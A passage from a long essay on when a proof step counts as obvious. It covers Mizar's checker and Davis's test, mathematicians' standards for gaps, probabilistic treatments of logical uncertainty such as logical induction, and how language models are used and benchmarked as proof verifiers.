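Mizar's rule and Davis's test each accept some steps that the other rejects. Mizar's checker refutes each case separately, so it can use different instances of a premise in different cases, which the one-instance test does not allow. Alama gives an example that passes the test but that Mizar would not accept in one step. The premises are "every L is a D" and "if anything is both an L and a D, then nothing is a D", and the conclusion is "if anything is an L, then nothing is a D". Suppose the conclusion is false, so that some a is an L and some b is a D. The first premise implies that a is a D, and the second then implies that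 b is not a D, which is a contradiction. This argument uses only one instance of each premise, although Alama says that no single choice of instances works here.

Mizar rejects some steps for reasons that would puzzle a mathematician. Grabowski, Korniłowicz and Naumowicz warn in *Mizar in a Nutshell* that when an author introduces an object with two properties, the checker may report an error if the properties are in a different order from the earlier statement. The same manual uses induction to prove that 2 divides n(n + 1), the remark that variant A leaves out. The checker cannot find an induction by itself, so the author has to state the property, prove it for 0, prove that it passes from k to k + 1, and then invoke induction by name. The example is meant to illustrate induction, and a shorter proof may exist.

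Which steps count as obvious also depends on what the author has imported. The checker does arithmetic automatically only if the author has enabled this at the start of the file, so the same line can pass in one file and fail in another.

Andrzej Trybulec reported on the Mizar mailing list that a colleague had built a more powerful version of the checker, but that the developers had then decided to be more careful. The version they released could combine two general premises, but only in a very restricted way. Hundreds of proofs in the library turned out to be reducible to a single line, though Trybulec thought that many of these reductions had nothing to do with the new checker. The library became only about 0.1% shorter, but authors had already divided their proofs into steps that the earlier, weaker checker would accept.

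### Automation with a time limit

Other proof assistants use general-purpose search to fill gaps. Wiedijk's *The Mathematical Vernacular* compares Mizar with Isabelle, whose tool "blast" looks for any first-order proof of a step from the lines the author cites. If the step does not follow, the search may never end. Wiedijk notes that checking a step with Mizar's weaker rule always ends in a yes or no and is much faster. In 2023 Carneiro's version of Mizar checked the entire Mizar library in 11.8 minutes on eight processor cores.

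A search that may never end needs a cut-off, so in practice these systems treat a step as obvious if the search finishes within the limit. Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which sends problems to outside provers, has a limit in seconds. Lean, another proof assistant, measures memory allocation in "heartbeats", with a default limit of 200,000. Because this limit does not depend on time, a proof that passes on a fast computer will not fail on a slow one.

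Under Davis's test, an extra premise never makes an obvious step fail, because the Herbrand proof need not use it. A search with a cut-off can fail because of an extra premise, since the program may reach the cut-off while trying irrelevant instances. So two authors could cite the same essential facts for the same step and get different results because one of them also cited an unneeded theorem.

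Search can also accept steps that readers find baffling. One example is the drinker's principle: in any bar with at least one person in it, there is someone such that, if that person is drinking, everyone is drinking. Wiedijk gives a very explicit proof of about thirty lines and a shorter one for human readers. The shorter proof has two cases. If everyone is drinking, any person satisfies the principle. Otherwise, anyone who is not drinking satisfies it, because the "if" clause is false for that person. Wiedijk points out that a checker with full first-order search can accept the statement without either proof.

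### Chains of obvious steps

Obviousness is not transitive. Q can be obvious from some premises, and R can be obvious from those premises together with Q, even though R is not obvious from the premises alone. The divisibility example shows this for the one-instance test. "2 divides b" passes the test, and "2 divides c" passes once "2 divides b" is added to the premises, but "2 divides c" fails from the original premises alone.

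Artur Korniłowicz described a similar case from Mizar's own library in a 2011 mailing list exchange. A theorem about sets says that if X is contained in Y, then X is contained in the union of Z and Y. Its original proof had three steps after the opening assumption. When the developers let the checker combine two general premises, it accepted the theorem in a single step that cited two earlier theorems. Further experiments weakened the checker, and Korniłowicz rewrote the proof as two steps, first showing that Y is contained in the union and then concluding that X is too. The checker accepted each of these steps but no longer accepted them combined into one. Korniłowicz thought this version much nicer than the original. Alama was undecided about the one-step version. He had needed to look twice to see that the theorem was valid, but was then content to accept it without a proof.

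Under any reasonable definition, obviousness cannot be transitive. If it were, any chain of obvious steps would itself count as an obvious step, just as beliefs closed under single steps are closed under whole chains of them, and variant B would pass. A proof can therefore consist entirely of obvious steps and still establish something that nobody would have found obvious.

Mizar includes a program, Relinfer, that marks lines the checker can do without. Grabowski and colleagues call it the only controversial tool of its kind, because some of the lines it marks are crucial for understanding the idea of the proof. An author who followed all its suggestions could end up with a few lines, each supported by a long list of labels. Pak (2014) adds in *Improving Legibility of Natural Deduction Proofs Is Not Trivial* that steps obvious to proof writers are often not obvious to the checker, and vice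 versa. Mizar's developers therefore let authors decide which of the marked lines to delete.

### What mathematicians accept

Mathematicians may not agree enough about which steps need justification for their judgement to serve as a checker's standard. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

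Inglis and colleagues showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most of them did not change their minds. This suggests that the two groups had different standards for what an argument may leave unjustified, rather than that the first had simply overlooked a problem. Because the evidence concerns only one argument, it cannot show how often such disagreements occur.

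Later results suggest that such disagreements may be uncommon for ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might not share their view.

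These experiments recorded verdicts on whole arguments, which a reader can reject for an error as well as for a gap. Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians as they judged purported proofs, and interviewed them afterwards, to find out how readers reach their verdicts. Sometimes the mathematicians rigorously proved a doubtful step, and at other times they relied on informal reasoning or tried examples. Examples don't establish a general claim, so some steps that a mathematician accepts are not strictly verified. The mathematicians also judged an argument differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written it.

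Readers of published proofs may not examine every step. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians and identified three strategies. A reader may go through a proof line by line, break it into larger modules and see how they fit together, or trust it because other mathematicians have already read it. A referee who leaves a step unexamined has not necessarily found it obvious. Published proofs are therefore an imperfect guide to which gaps are acceptable, since some gaps may have survived only because no one looked at them closely.

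### Gaps that authors leave on purpose

Don Fallis's *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003) classifies gaps in proofs by what the author has done about them. An author leaves an inferential gap if the argument they have in mind is not actually a proof. They leave an enthymematic gap if they have worked out some steps but not written them down. They leave an untraversed gap if they have never directly checked that each step of the argument they have in mind follows from earlier ones.

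Variant A contains an enthymematic gap if its author noticed that k(k + 1) is even but left this out as unnecessary. The gap is untraversed if the author assumed there would be a factor of 2 without working out where it came from. The written proof is the same in both cases, so a checker that can fill the gap may pass the step either way, even though the author worked out the proof only in the first case.

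Fallis argues that mathematicians knowingly leave gaps in proofs where they have not verified the steps themselves, and that their colleagues often accept this. For example, nobody may bother to carry out a long calculation because it closely follows a familiar pattern. If he is right, a proof can be acceptable even when its author has not verified every step. Requiring authors to do so would disqualify much published mathematics that other mathematicians rely on without trouble. This is a difficulty for the objection that mathematicians tolerate such gaps only for convenience and that a proof containing one is really a promise of a proof.

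Line Edslev Andersen's *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) draws on interviews with mathematicians about how they referee papers. She found that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds reach publication. This limit on what authors can leave out comes from referees' habits, not a written rule.

### Step, checker or audience

Davis's test makes obviousness a property of the step, because it mentions only the premises and the conclusion. Taylor's *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* gives this view some intuitive support. Taylor holds that the obvious steps are the ones a machine can automate, and compares them to finding one's way through a foreign airport, which a traveller can do without knowing the place well. The form of the statements shows what to do next in an obvious step, whereas solving a problem in number theory may depend on one ingenious observation. If obviousness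 depends on form, that would explain why mathematicians with very different training agree about typical proofs. It would not explain why they find a chain of three divisibilities easy and the drinker's principle strange, since a test based on form can rate either as more obvious.

The history of Mizar suggests that whether a step is obvious depends on the checker. The theorem about unions passed in one step, then failed after the developers changed a setting, although the theorem and its premises were the same. Carneiro describes the library as heavily overfitted to Mizar's checker, which often succeeds on steps in the library where outside provers fail. If an obvious step is whatever a given checker accepts, anyone can settle a dispute by running the program, but no checker can be too strong or too weak. Mizar's developers evidently believe that theirs can be. Urban praised Mizar for trying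 to get "human obviousness" right, which implies a standard outside the program.

That standard could come from the audience. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that an argument becomes a proof when people accept it as one. A weaker view is that an author may leave out whatever the intended readers can supply. On this view, Weber's mathematicians had good reason to treat students' arguments differently. But an audience seldom has a precise boundary. The 109 mathematicians in the calculus experiment were all active researchers reading undergraduate material, and they still disagreed.

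The intended audience seems the best basis for deciding which steps a checker should accept, but which steps it can accept depends on their form and the checker's budget. A strong checker may fill a gap that the intended readers could not, and it should then require the missing lines from the author even though it has verified the step. A weak checker may have to require more lines because it cannot fill a gap that every reader would find trivial, even though the proof was acceptable as it stood. Increasing the budget helps only the weak checker, since the strong one needs a description of the readers, such as what they already know and how much they are willing to work out for themselves.

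## Probabilities for steps that have not been verified

A checker can run out of budget before it fills a gap and still have good reason to think the step is valid. The author may rarely make mistakes, or similar steps may have held up many times before. A probability seems the natural way to record such reasons. The checker is uncertain about what follows from things it already knows. This is called logical uncertainty, and more thinking could remove it without any new facts about the world. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty.

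The theory describes a person's confidence with a function P, which gives every statement a number from 0 to 1. Its two main axioms are:

1. Normalisation: if φ is a logical truth, then P(φ) = 1.
2. Additivity: if φ and ψ cannot both be true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The probability axioms together imply that if φ entails ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the ordinary facts of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, as does any other statement. Anyone whose probabilities obey the axioms must then be at least as sure of the claim as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

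By the same reasoning, nobody could learn anything from a proof. Suppose a mathematician is certain of the axioms of set theory. If these axioms entail Fermat's Last Theorem, she must already give the theorem probability 1. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, she replaces P(φ) with P(φ | e), the probability of φ given e, when she learns e. A statement with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever she learns, so reading Wiles's proof could not make her more confident of the theorem.

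The usual defence of the axioms is that people who break them are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. Someone who gives a logical truth a probability of 0.9 should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is true, and will then lose 10 cents whatever happens. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out, following Ellery Eells, that the bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the seller does not. Such a loss seems to show that the seller was ignorant rather than irrational.

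### Three ways to weaken the axioms

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) discusses a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

His remedy weakens both axioms by replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. A logical truth must have probability 1 only if the person knows it, and probabilities must add up only if the person knows that the two statements exclude each other. Knowledge in this sense does not require logical omniscience, because someone can know P and "if P then Q" without having combined them to infer Q.

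Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) kept both axioms but changed the possible cases they refer to. Garber was answering an objection from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Einstein was already certain of the anomaly, so conditionalising on it could not have raised his confidence in the theory. Garber replied that Einstein had instead learned that the theory entails the anomaly. He also thought it absurd to call people irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above one million when nobody calls them irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

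To make such facts learnable, Garber limits the language to statements that matter for the problem at hand. The statement "A entails B", written A ⊢ B, enters this language as a single unit with no internal structure. A possible case is any assignment of "true" and "false" to the units. Some cases therefore make A ⊢ B false even when A does entail B, and its probability can be less than 1. One further condition gives the symbol some of the meaning of entailment:

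P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B)

This is a form of modus ponens. It gives probability zero to cases where A and A ⊢ B are true but B is false. Garber proves that a person can meet this condition and still be uncertain about nearly every statement of the form A ⊢ B.

He gives a numerical example. Let h be a theory and e an observation that is already certain.

| | h ⊢ e is true | h ⊢ e is false |
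|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first the theory has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Once we learn that it entails the observation, only the first column remains, and the theory's probability rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The condition also applies to proofs. If a checker is certain of the premises A, then its probability for the theorem B must be at least P(A ⊢ B). If it is 90% sure that the premises entail the theorem, it must be at least 90% sure of the theorem. It may be surer, since it can have other reasons to believe the theorem.

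However, Garber's agent is certain of every tautology in its own language. In variant A, the premises E → F, ¬E → F and F → D entail D by propositional logic alone, so an agent that is certain of all three must be certain of D. It must also be certain of the pigeonhole formulas, however large. No checker with a polynomial budget can recognize every tautology unless P = NP.

Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) makes normalisation depend on proofs. Roughly, a person considers a limited stock of statements, and the probabilities they assign must respect an entailment only if some proof of it uses only statements in that stock. Adding statements takes effort and makes more entailments binding.

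| Response | When a logical truth φ must have probability 1 | Whether D must be certain if the three premises are |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The person knows φ | Only if the person knows that D follows |
| Garber | φ is a tautology of the language chosen for the problem | Yes, if E, F and D are units of that language |
| Gaifman | φ has a proof within the limited stock of statements | Only if the stock contains a proof |

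All three allow a checker to give an unverified step a probability of 0.9, but they equally allow 0.2. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise criticize proposals that relax the axioms until someone has proved the implication, for not specifying which probabilities to use before then.

### Prices on unproved statements

Their own proposal, logical induction, restricts how probabilities may develop over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market with three components:

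- A deductive process publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws any. For example, on day n it could list every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A computable sequence of prices gives each sentence φ a value Pₙ(φ) on day n. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, anyone can buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.
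- Traders are programs that place orders each day after seeing the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise no price would be stable for a sentence such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents", because every trader would buy it just below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents. If orders are continuous, a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

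On any day, we can value a trader's holdings under each assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these possible values have a lower limit over time but no upper limit, which means it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

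The condition is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows one fact about π can still make a profit, but no efficient strategy can keep profiting forever at limited risk. This implies many properties, including that the price of every sentence must converge. If the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 forever.

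For a checker, the most relevant property of a logical inductor is that it can assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program can write down a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of which are theorems. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process takes far longer than n days to prove φₙ. If the price stayed at 90 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on some of those days, wait for the proofs, and gain at least 10 cents on each share. For example, if each φₙ states that a slow program's output on input n falls within a certain range, the prices come to reflect this pattern before anyone has run the program on the later inputs.

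When no efficient program can find a pattern, the prices come to match frequencies. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

These guarantees don't apply to any particular step on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days. So we could set the price of variant C's false claim, that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, at $1 for the first million days, and the result would still meet the criterion. They acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast its prices improve, and they call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

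### Judging probabilities over many steps

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that it makes no sense to ask for the best probability of a single mathematical statement. The best answer is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a program could have that answer built in. We can only assess a method that assigns probabilities to a whole class of statements. He therefore fixes a class of questions and a limit on computing, and compares the methods that stay within the limit by their average penalty on the kinds of questions that come up in practice.

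One common penalty is the Brier score, (x − t)², where x is the probability given and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is not. Suppose 90% of a large class of proof steps are valid, and a checker cannot tell which ones. If it always answers 0.9, its average penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The average is 0.1 if it always answers 1 and 0.25 if it always answers 0.5. A checker with enough computation to settle every step would have no penalty, so the score also measures how much extra computation would reduce the penalty.

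The result depends heavily on the class. MacFie notes that if we score a method by its worst case, its best policy is to give every statement a probability of one half, unless it can solve the problem exactly. He also leaves out statements that may have neither a proof nor a refutation, because nobody could settle a bet on them.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined an abstract from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true with probability greater than 0.99999. MacFie doubts that such a number could be fully objective, since it would depend on which other questions one grouped with the conjecture. A checker's "90% likely to be valid" has the same weakness, and means little until we know which steps the 90% refers to.

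### Arithmetic for a long proof

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For a 95% chance that the whole proof is sound, each step would need about a 99.9% chance of being sound. Even at 99.9% per step, a proof of more than 700 steps probably contains an error.

This calculation gives the probability that the proof is sound, but the theorem may be true even if a step is wrong. If half of the flawed proofs in a field still have true conclusions, a 61% chance that the proof is sound means roughly an 80% chance that the theorem is true.

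Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, 50 steps that are each 99% likely to be sound have a joint probability anywhere from 0.50 to 0.99. The lower figure applies if no two errors occur together, so that their chances add up to 50%. The higher figure applies if the steps are either all sound or all unsound, for instance because their only possible point of failure is the same doubtful lemma. If the steps form five groups of ten, each depending only on its own lemma, and the lemmas are independent, the figure is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

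Errors can also be correlated because they have the same author. Suppose half of all authors get 99.9% of their steps right and the other half get 98.1% right. The average is still 99%, but the chance that a 50-step proof by an unknown author is sound rises from 61% to about 67%. In this case, checking some steps gives information about the rest. If the first 25 are sound, the author is more likely to be a careful one, and the remaining 25 have an 84% chance of being sound, compared with 78% if errors were independent.

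An alternative route to the conclusion can help much more. Suppose an author proves the theorem in two ways, each with 25 steps that are 99% likely to be sound. Each route fails with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 0.22. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.22², or about 0.05, so the same number of steps now gives a 95% chance that at least one route is sound. But if both routes also rely on a lemma with a 10% chance of being false, the figure falls to about 86%, and no number of extra routes through that lemma can raise it above 90%. Shared errors reduce the benefit of having several chains, even though they make a single chain safer.

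### Searching for a flaw and finding none

A checker that cannot prove a step can look for a counterexample or a misapplied rule. Let the step have a 90% chance of being sound beforehand, and suppose the search finds a flaw 60% of the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.96

The 0.4 is the chance that the search misses an existing flaw. Passing the search cuts the probability that a step is flawed by more than half, but about one in 23 steps that pass is still flawed. For a step that passes to be 99% likely to be correct, the search would have to find about 91% of flaws.

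A second search of the same quality raises the probability to 0.98 if its misses are independent of the first search's, but leaves it at 0.96 if it misses exactly the same flaws. The difference matters when people combine repeated verdicts from one language model, whose mistakes may well recur.

Real searches also raise false alarms. If this one also flags 5% of sound steps, a clean result still gives a probability of about 0.96 that the step is sound. But a flagged step has a 43% chance of being sound, because sound steps are much more common than flawed ones. The checker should therefore confirm the alleged flaw before reporting the step as invalid.

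The same search can be useful for a whole proof. Suppose a proof has 50 independent steps, each 99% likely to be sound, and the search never flags a sound step. If a checker runs it on every step and finds nothing, the probability that they are all sound rises from 0.61 to about 0.82. All these results depend on the starting probabilities, which have to come from the base rate of correct steps or proofs in the material the checker sees.

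### How belief in long proofs can exceed belief in their steps

Mathematicians are often far more confident in theorems with long proofs than multiplying the probabilities of the steps would justify. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, propose a model of how this could happen. They represent a proof as a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. At any moment, a simulated reader either believes or disbelieves each claim, and the reader repeatedly revises one of these beliefs based on the neighbouring claims. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of time spent believing it.

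A claim gains support by deduction from the claims it rests on and by abduction from consequences that seem true. For example, people learn more about the axioms than about the sum from a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. In the model, the reader starts with only a mild bias towards believing each claim, and the error rate is the chance that the reader draws the wrong conclusion across a single link between claims.

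Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs in the proof assistant Coq and on four texts written by people: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. As the error rate fell, belief rose abruptly from uncertainty to near certainty. With a 1% error rate, belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for most of the Coq proofs. For the Four Colour Theorem, whose network had 12,407 claims, it was 0.989. If each of those claims independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all of them were right would be about 10⁻⁵⁴.

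This happens because influence weakens along any one path through the network, but the number of paths between two claims can grow fast enough to make up for it. A simple chain of steps has only one path and shows no such jump. The result for Wiles's proof was lower, at 0.941, and Viteri and DeDeo attribute part of the difference to omissions. Authors writing for people do not cite common lemmas every time they use them, which removes links that would otherwise connect distant parts of the proof. Leaving out an obvious reference may therefore lower the reader's confidence somewhat, even when the reader understands the proof just as well.

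Disbelief can spread through the network as easily as belief. It tends to stop at the edges of modules, so a reader can become confident in one module while still doubting another. Modules are groups of claims with many links among themselves and few to the rest. More trust in abduction can make the reader less certain overall. If abduction dominates, the reader's confidence depends entirely on whether the conclusion seems true, and well-supported axioms can no longer counteract doubts about it.

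Viteri and DeDeo stress that the model describes how people come to believe proofs and does not show that those beliefs are justified. A flawed proof may also have many plausible consequences and produce the same sudden confidence, but they had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on. A checker that reasoned as the model does could wrongly accept a bad step whenever it led to a familiar conclusion. The student who inferred that 8 divides n² − 1 from the fact that 4 does reached a true and well-known conclusion, and a checker using abduction would count this in favour of the inference.

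### Four verdicts on an unverified step

To get from a probability to a verdict, we also need to know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose accepting an unsound step carries a loss of 100, rejecting a sound one a loss of 10, and abstaining a loss of 2, because someone else then has to examine the step. If p is the probability that the step is sound, the expected loss is 100(1 − p) for accepting, 10p for rejecting and 2 for abstaining. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.98, rejecting when p is below 0.2, and abstaining in between.

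With these costs, the checker should abstain on a step with probability 0.96 after one clean search, since accepting it would cost about 4 units on average. After a second clean, independent search, accepting costs about 1.7 units on average and becomes the best choice. If nobody could take over the step and the checker had to accept or reject it, the checker should accept at any probability above 100/110, or about 0.91.

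A checker can also accept a step conditionally on a named lemma. In variant A, it might fail to show that k(k + 1) is even but confirm that 8 divides n² − 1 if k(k + 1) is even. It has then verified the conditional claim, and the only remaining doubt is whether k(k + 1) is even, a short statement that someone else can prove or refute. Mathematicians do the same when they publish theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers.

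| Verdict | What the checker commits itself to | Costs that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The step is sound | Errors are cheap or easy to undo, and review or delay is expensive |
| Reject | The author has not shown the step | False acceptance is expensive, and the author can easily supply the missing lines |
| Abstain | Nothing about the step | Both kinds of mistake are expensive, and a better-equipped reviewer is available |
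| Accept conditionally | The step is sound if the lemma is true | Much of the proof rests on one doubtful statement, and readers will keep track of the condition |

Conditional acceptance saves the most work when several steps share a lemma. If ten steps rely on it, abstaining on each would give a total loss of 20 units under the values above, while referring the lemma to a reviewer once might give a loss of 2. But later readers may forget the condition and treat the steps as verified.

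The checker should apply its threshold to the whole proof. Fifty steps at 0.99 would each pass a threshold of 0.98, but if errors are independent, the proof has only a 61% chance of being sound. Acceptance above a threshold is therefore not closed under conjunction, which means a reasoner can rationally accept each of two steps without accepting both together.

The probability must also be about the question the checker has to answer. A checker could be 99.9% sure that the axioms of set theory entail Fermat's Last Theorem and still give a probability close to zero that variant B's author has proved it. Accepting variant B conditionally would not help, because the only lemma that would complete its argument is the theorem itself or something about as hard to prove. A condition is useful only if the lemma is substantially easier to settle than the step that depends on it.

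## How language models are made to check proofs

A language model could return any of these four verdicts, but most procedures require only that it accept or reject a proof. The procedures differ in how much of the proof the model examines at a time, what it may assume, and what happens when it gets stuck.

### A single verdict on the whole proof

The simplest procedure is to give the model a theorem and its proof, ask it to look for errors, and take its answer as the verdict. No rule determines which steps the model treats as obvious, and its answer need not report which gaps it filled and which it skipped. The model has to accept or reject the proof even if it cannot verify a step, so it may accept a doubtful step because it looks like something that is usually true.

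Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested this procedure on 1,000 human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems. They counted a solution as valid only if it had received full marks. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, accepted 91.7% of the valid solutions, but its combined score implies that it rejected only about two-thirds of the others. Strong and weak models accepted valid proofs at almost the same rate and differed mainly in how many errors they found.

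### Rejecting a proof if any pass finds an error

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second pass may find an error that the first one missed. A pass is one complete run, including any reasoning the model writes before its verdict. Suppose each pass has a 30% chance of finding a particular error. In eight independent passes, there is a 94% chance that at least one finds it, but only a 6% chance that more than half do. This is why majority voting barely helped in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

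Pessimistic verification accepts a proof only if all k review passes accept it. *AI Mathematician* (2025) describes an earlier system that applied this rule to its own lemmas, on the grounds that a valid proof should satisfy every reviewer. Each review had to include reasons for any objections so that the system could repair the proof. Lemmas that kept failing were discarded.

Requiring every pass to accept a proof reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If a single pass accepts 79% of valid proofs and the passes are independent, two passes accept 0.79² ≈ 62% of them. Eight accept 0.79⁸ ≈ 15% and so reject 85%, which is more than most people would tolerate.

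Real passes lose fewer valid proofs because they are correlated. The same model reads the same text each time, so if it follows a step once, it will probably follow it again. For example, suppose 70% of valid proofs are straightforward and each pass accepts them with probability 0.99. The other 30% leave out something the model often fails to supply, and each pass accepts them with probability 0.32. The average acceptance rate per pass is still 79%. After eight passes, almost none of the hard proofs survive, but 92% of the straightforward ones do, so the checker accepts about 65% of all valid proofs. If passes are independent for any given proof, differences between proofs can only reduce the loss, because the average of p⁸ is never lower than the eighth power of the average p, where p is the probability that a pass accepts a given valid proof.

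Correlation also makes extra passes less useful for finding errors. If the model misunderstands a theorem that the proof misapplies, every pass is likely to miss the mistake.

Huang and colleagues got their best results by varying which part of the proof each check covers. Their progressive method has the model check the whole proof first, then concentrate on each half, then on each quarter, for up to seven checks. It stops as soon as a check finds an error, so proofs with obvious mistakes take little compute. With GPT-5-mini, the share of valid solutions accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, while the share of invalid ones rejected rose from about 66% to 81.6%. Seven independent checks, each as likely to reject a valid solution as the original check, would have accepted only about 55% of valid solutions. The comparison is rough because most of the checks covered only part of a solution and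 short solutions needed fewer of them.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 solutions that graders had marked valid but GPT-5-mini had rejected. In 10 of them, the model had found a serious error that the graders missed. Six of the other objections concerned minor errors and four were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Pessimistic checking rejects a proof on a single objection, so it suits a checker whose objections are usually sound.

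They also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, revise its answers to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with twelve passes over the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checking. Progressive checking also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve passes. Six problems are too few to measure the difference well.

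Under the pessimistic rule, one pass that reports an error is enough to reject a proof. A proof that skips an obvious step is therefore accepted only if the model fills or overlooks the gap in every pass. The rule also makes rejection more likely when the model cannot verify a step, since any one pass may treat this as an error.

### Checking each step against listed premises

A stricter procedure asks the model to write out each step in full and list everything the step depends on. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, sorts these dependencies into three groups:

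- The local context consists of statements from the proof itself that still apply at that point. An assumption made for one case, for instance, lapses when the case ends.
- External knowledge consists of substantial results from elsewhere. For each one, the model must write down the exact statement, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why the result applies.
- The background theory consists of trivial facts and rules, such as modus ponens and routine algebra.

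A step is valid if its conclusion follows from the local context and the external knowledge, using the background theory. In variant A, the model can treat "one of two consecutive numbers is even" as background and so verify the step. The model still determines what counts as trivial, but it now has to write down the missing remark, so a person can inspect it.

The instructions also forbid the model to verify a step by substituting a different argument. Without this rule, it could pass variant B by citing Wiles's paper. It could also prove in another way that 8 divides n² − 1, and so pass the student who inferred this from the fact that 4 divides it. However, no separate program checks that the model follows the rule.

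Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the model has written a complete derivation and supported all the external results in it. It becomes "flawed" only if the model can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem; failing to prove the step is not enough. A further check then determines whether the fault is real or only an unstated convention. If it is only a convention, the step becomes open again. The model may also split a step that is too coarse.

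These labels correspond to the "Yes", "?" and "No" of algorithmic knowledge, but the final verdict has only two values. The system accepts the proof if it verifies every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five consecutive attempts neither verify an open step nor split one. A proof with one step left open therefore gets the same verdict as one with a confirmed flaw, although the record of the steps shows the difference.

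Sun tested the system on 21 proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three trials. A system got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and found an actual error in it.

| Procedure | Valid proofs accepted, out of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, out of 10 |
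|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one verdict on the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one verdict after a strict reading | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, step by step with listed premises | 8 | 10 |

The full system caught all ten invalid proofs, but the sample is very small. A checker that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. The system gave identical verdicts in all three trials, which shows that it is consistent but does not enlarge the sample. Checking one sentence at a time, without the lists of premises, gave the same number of correct verdicts as the full system, 18 out of 21, so the lists may have only exchanged one false acceptance for one false rejection.

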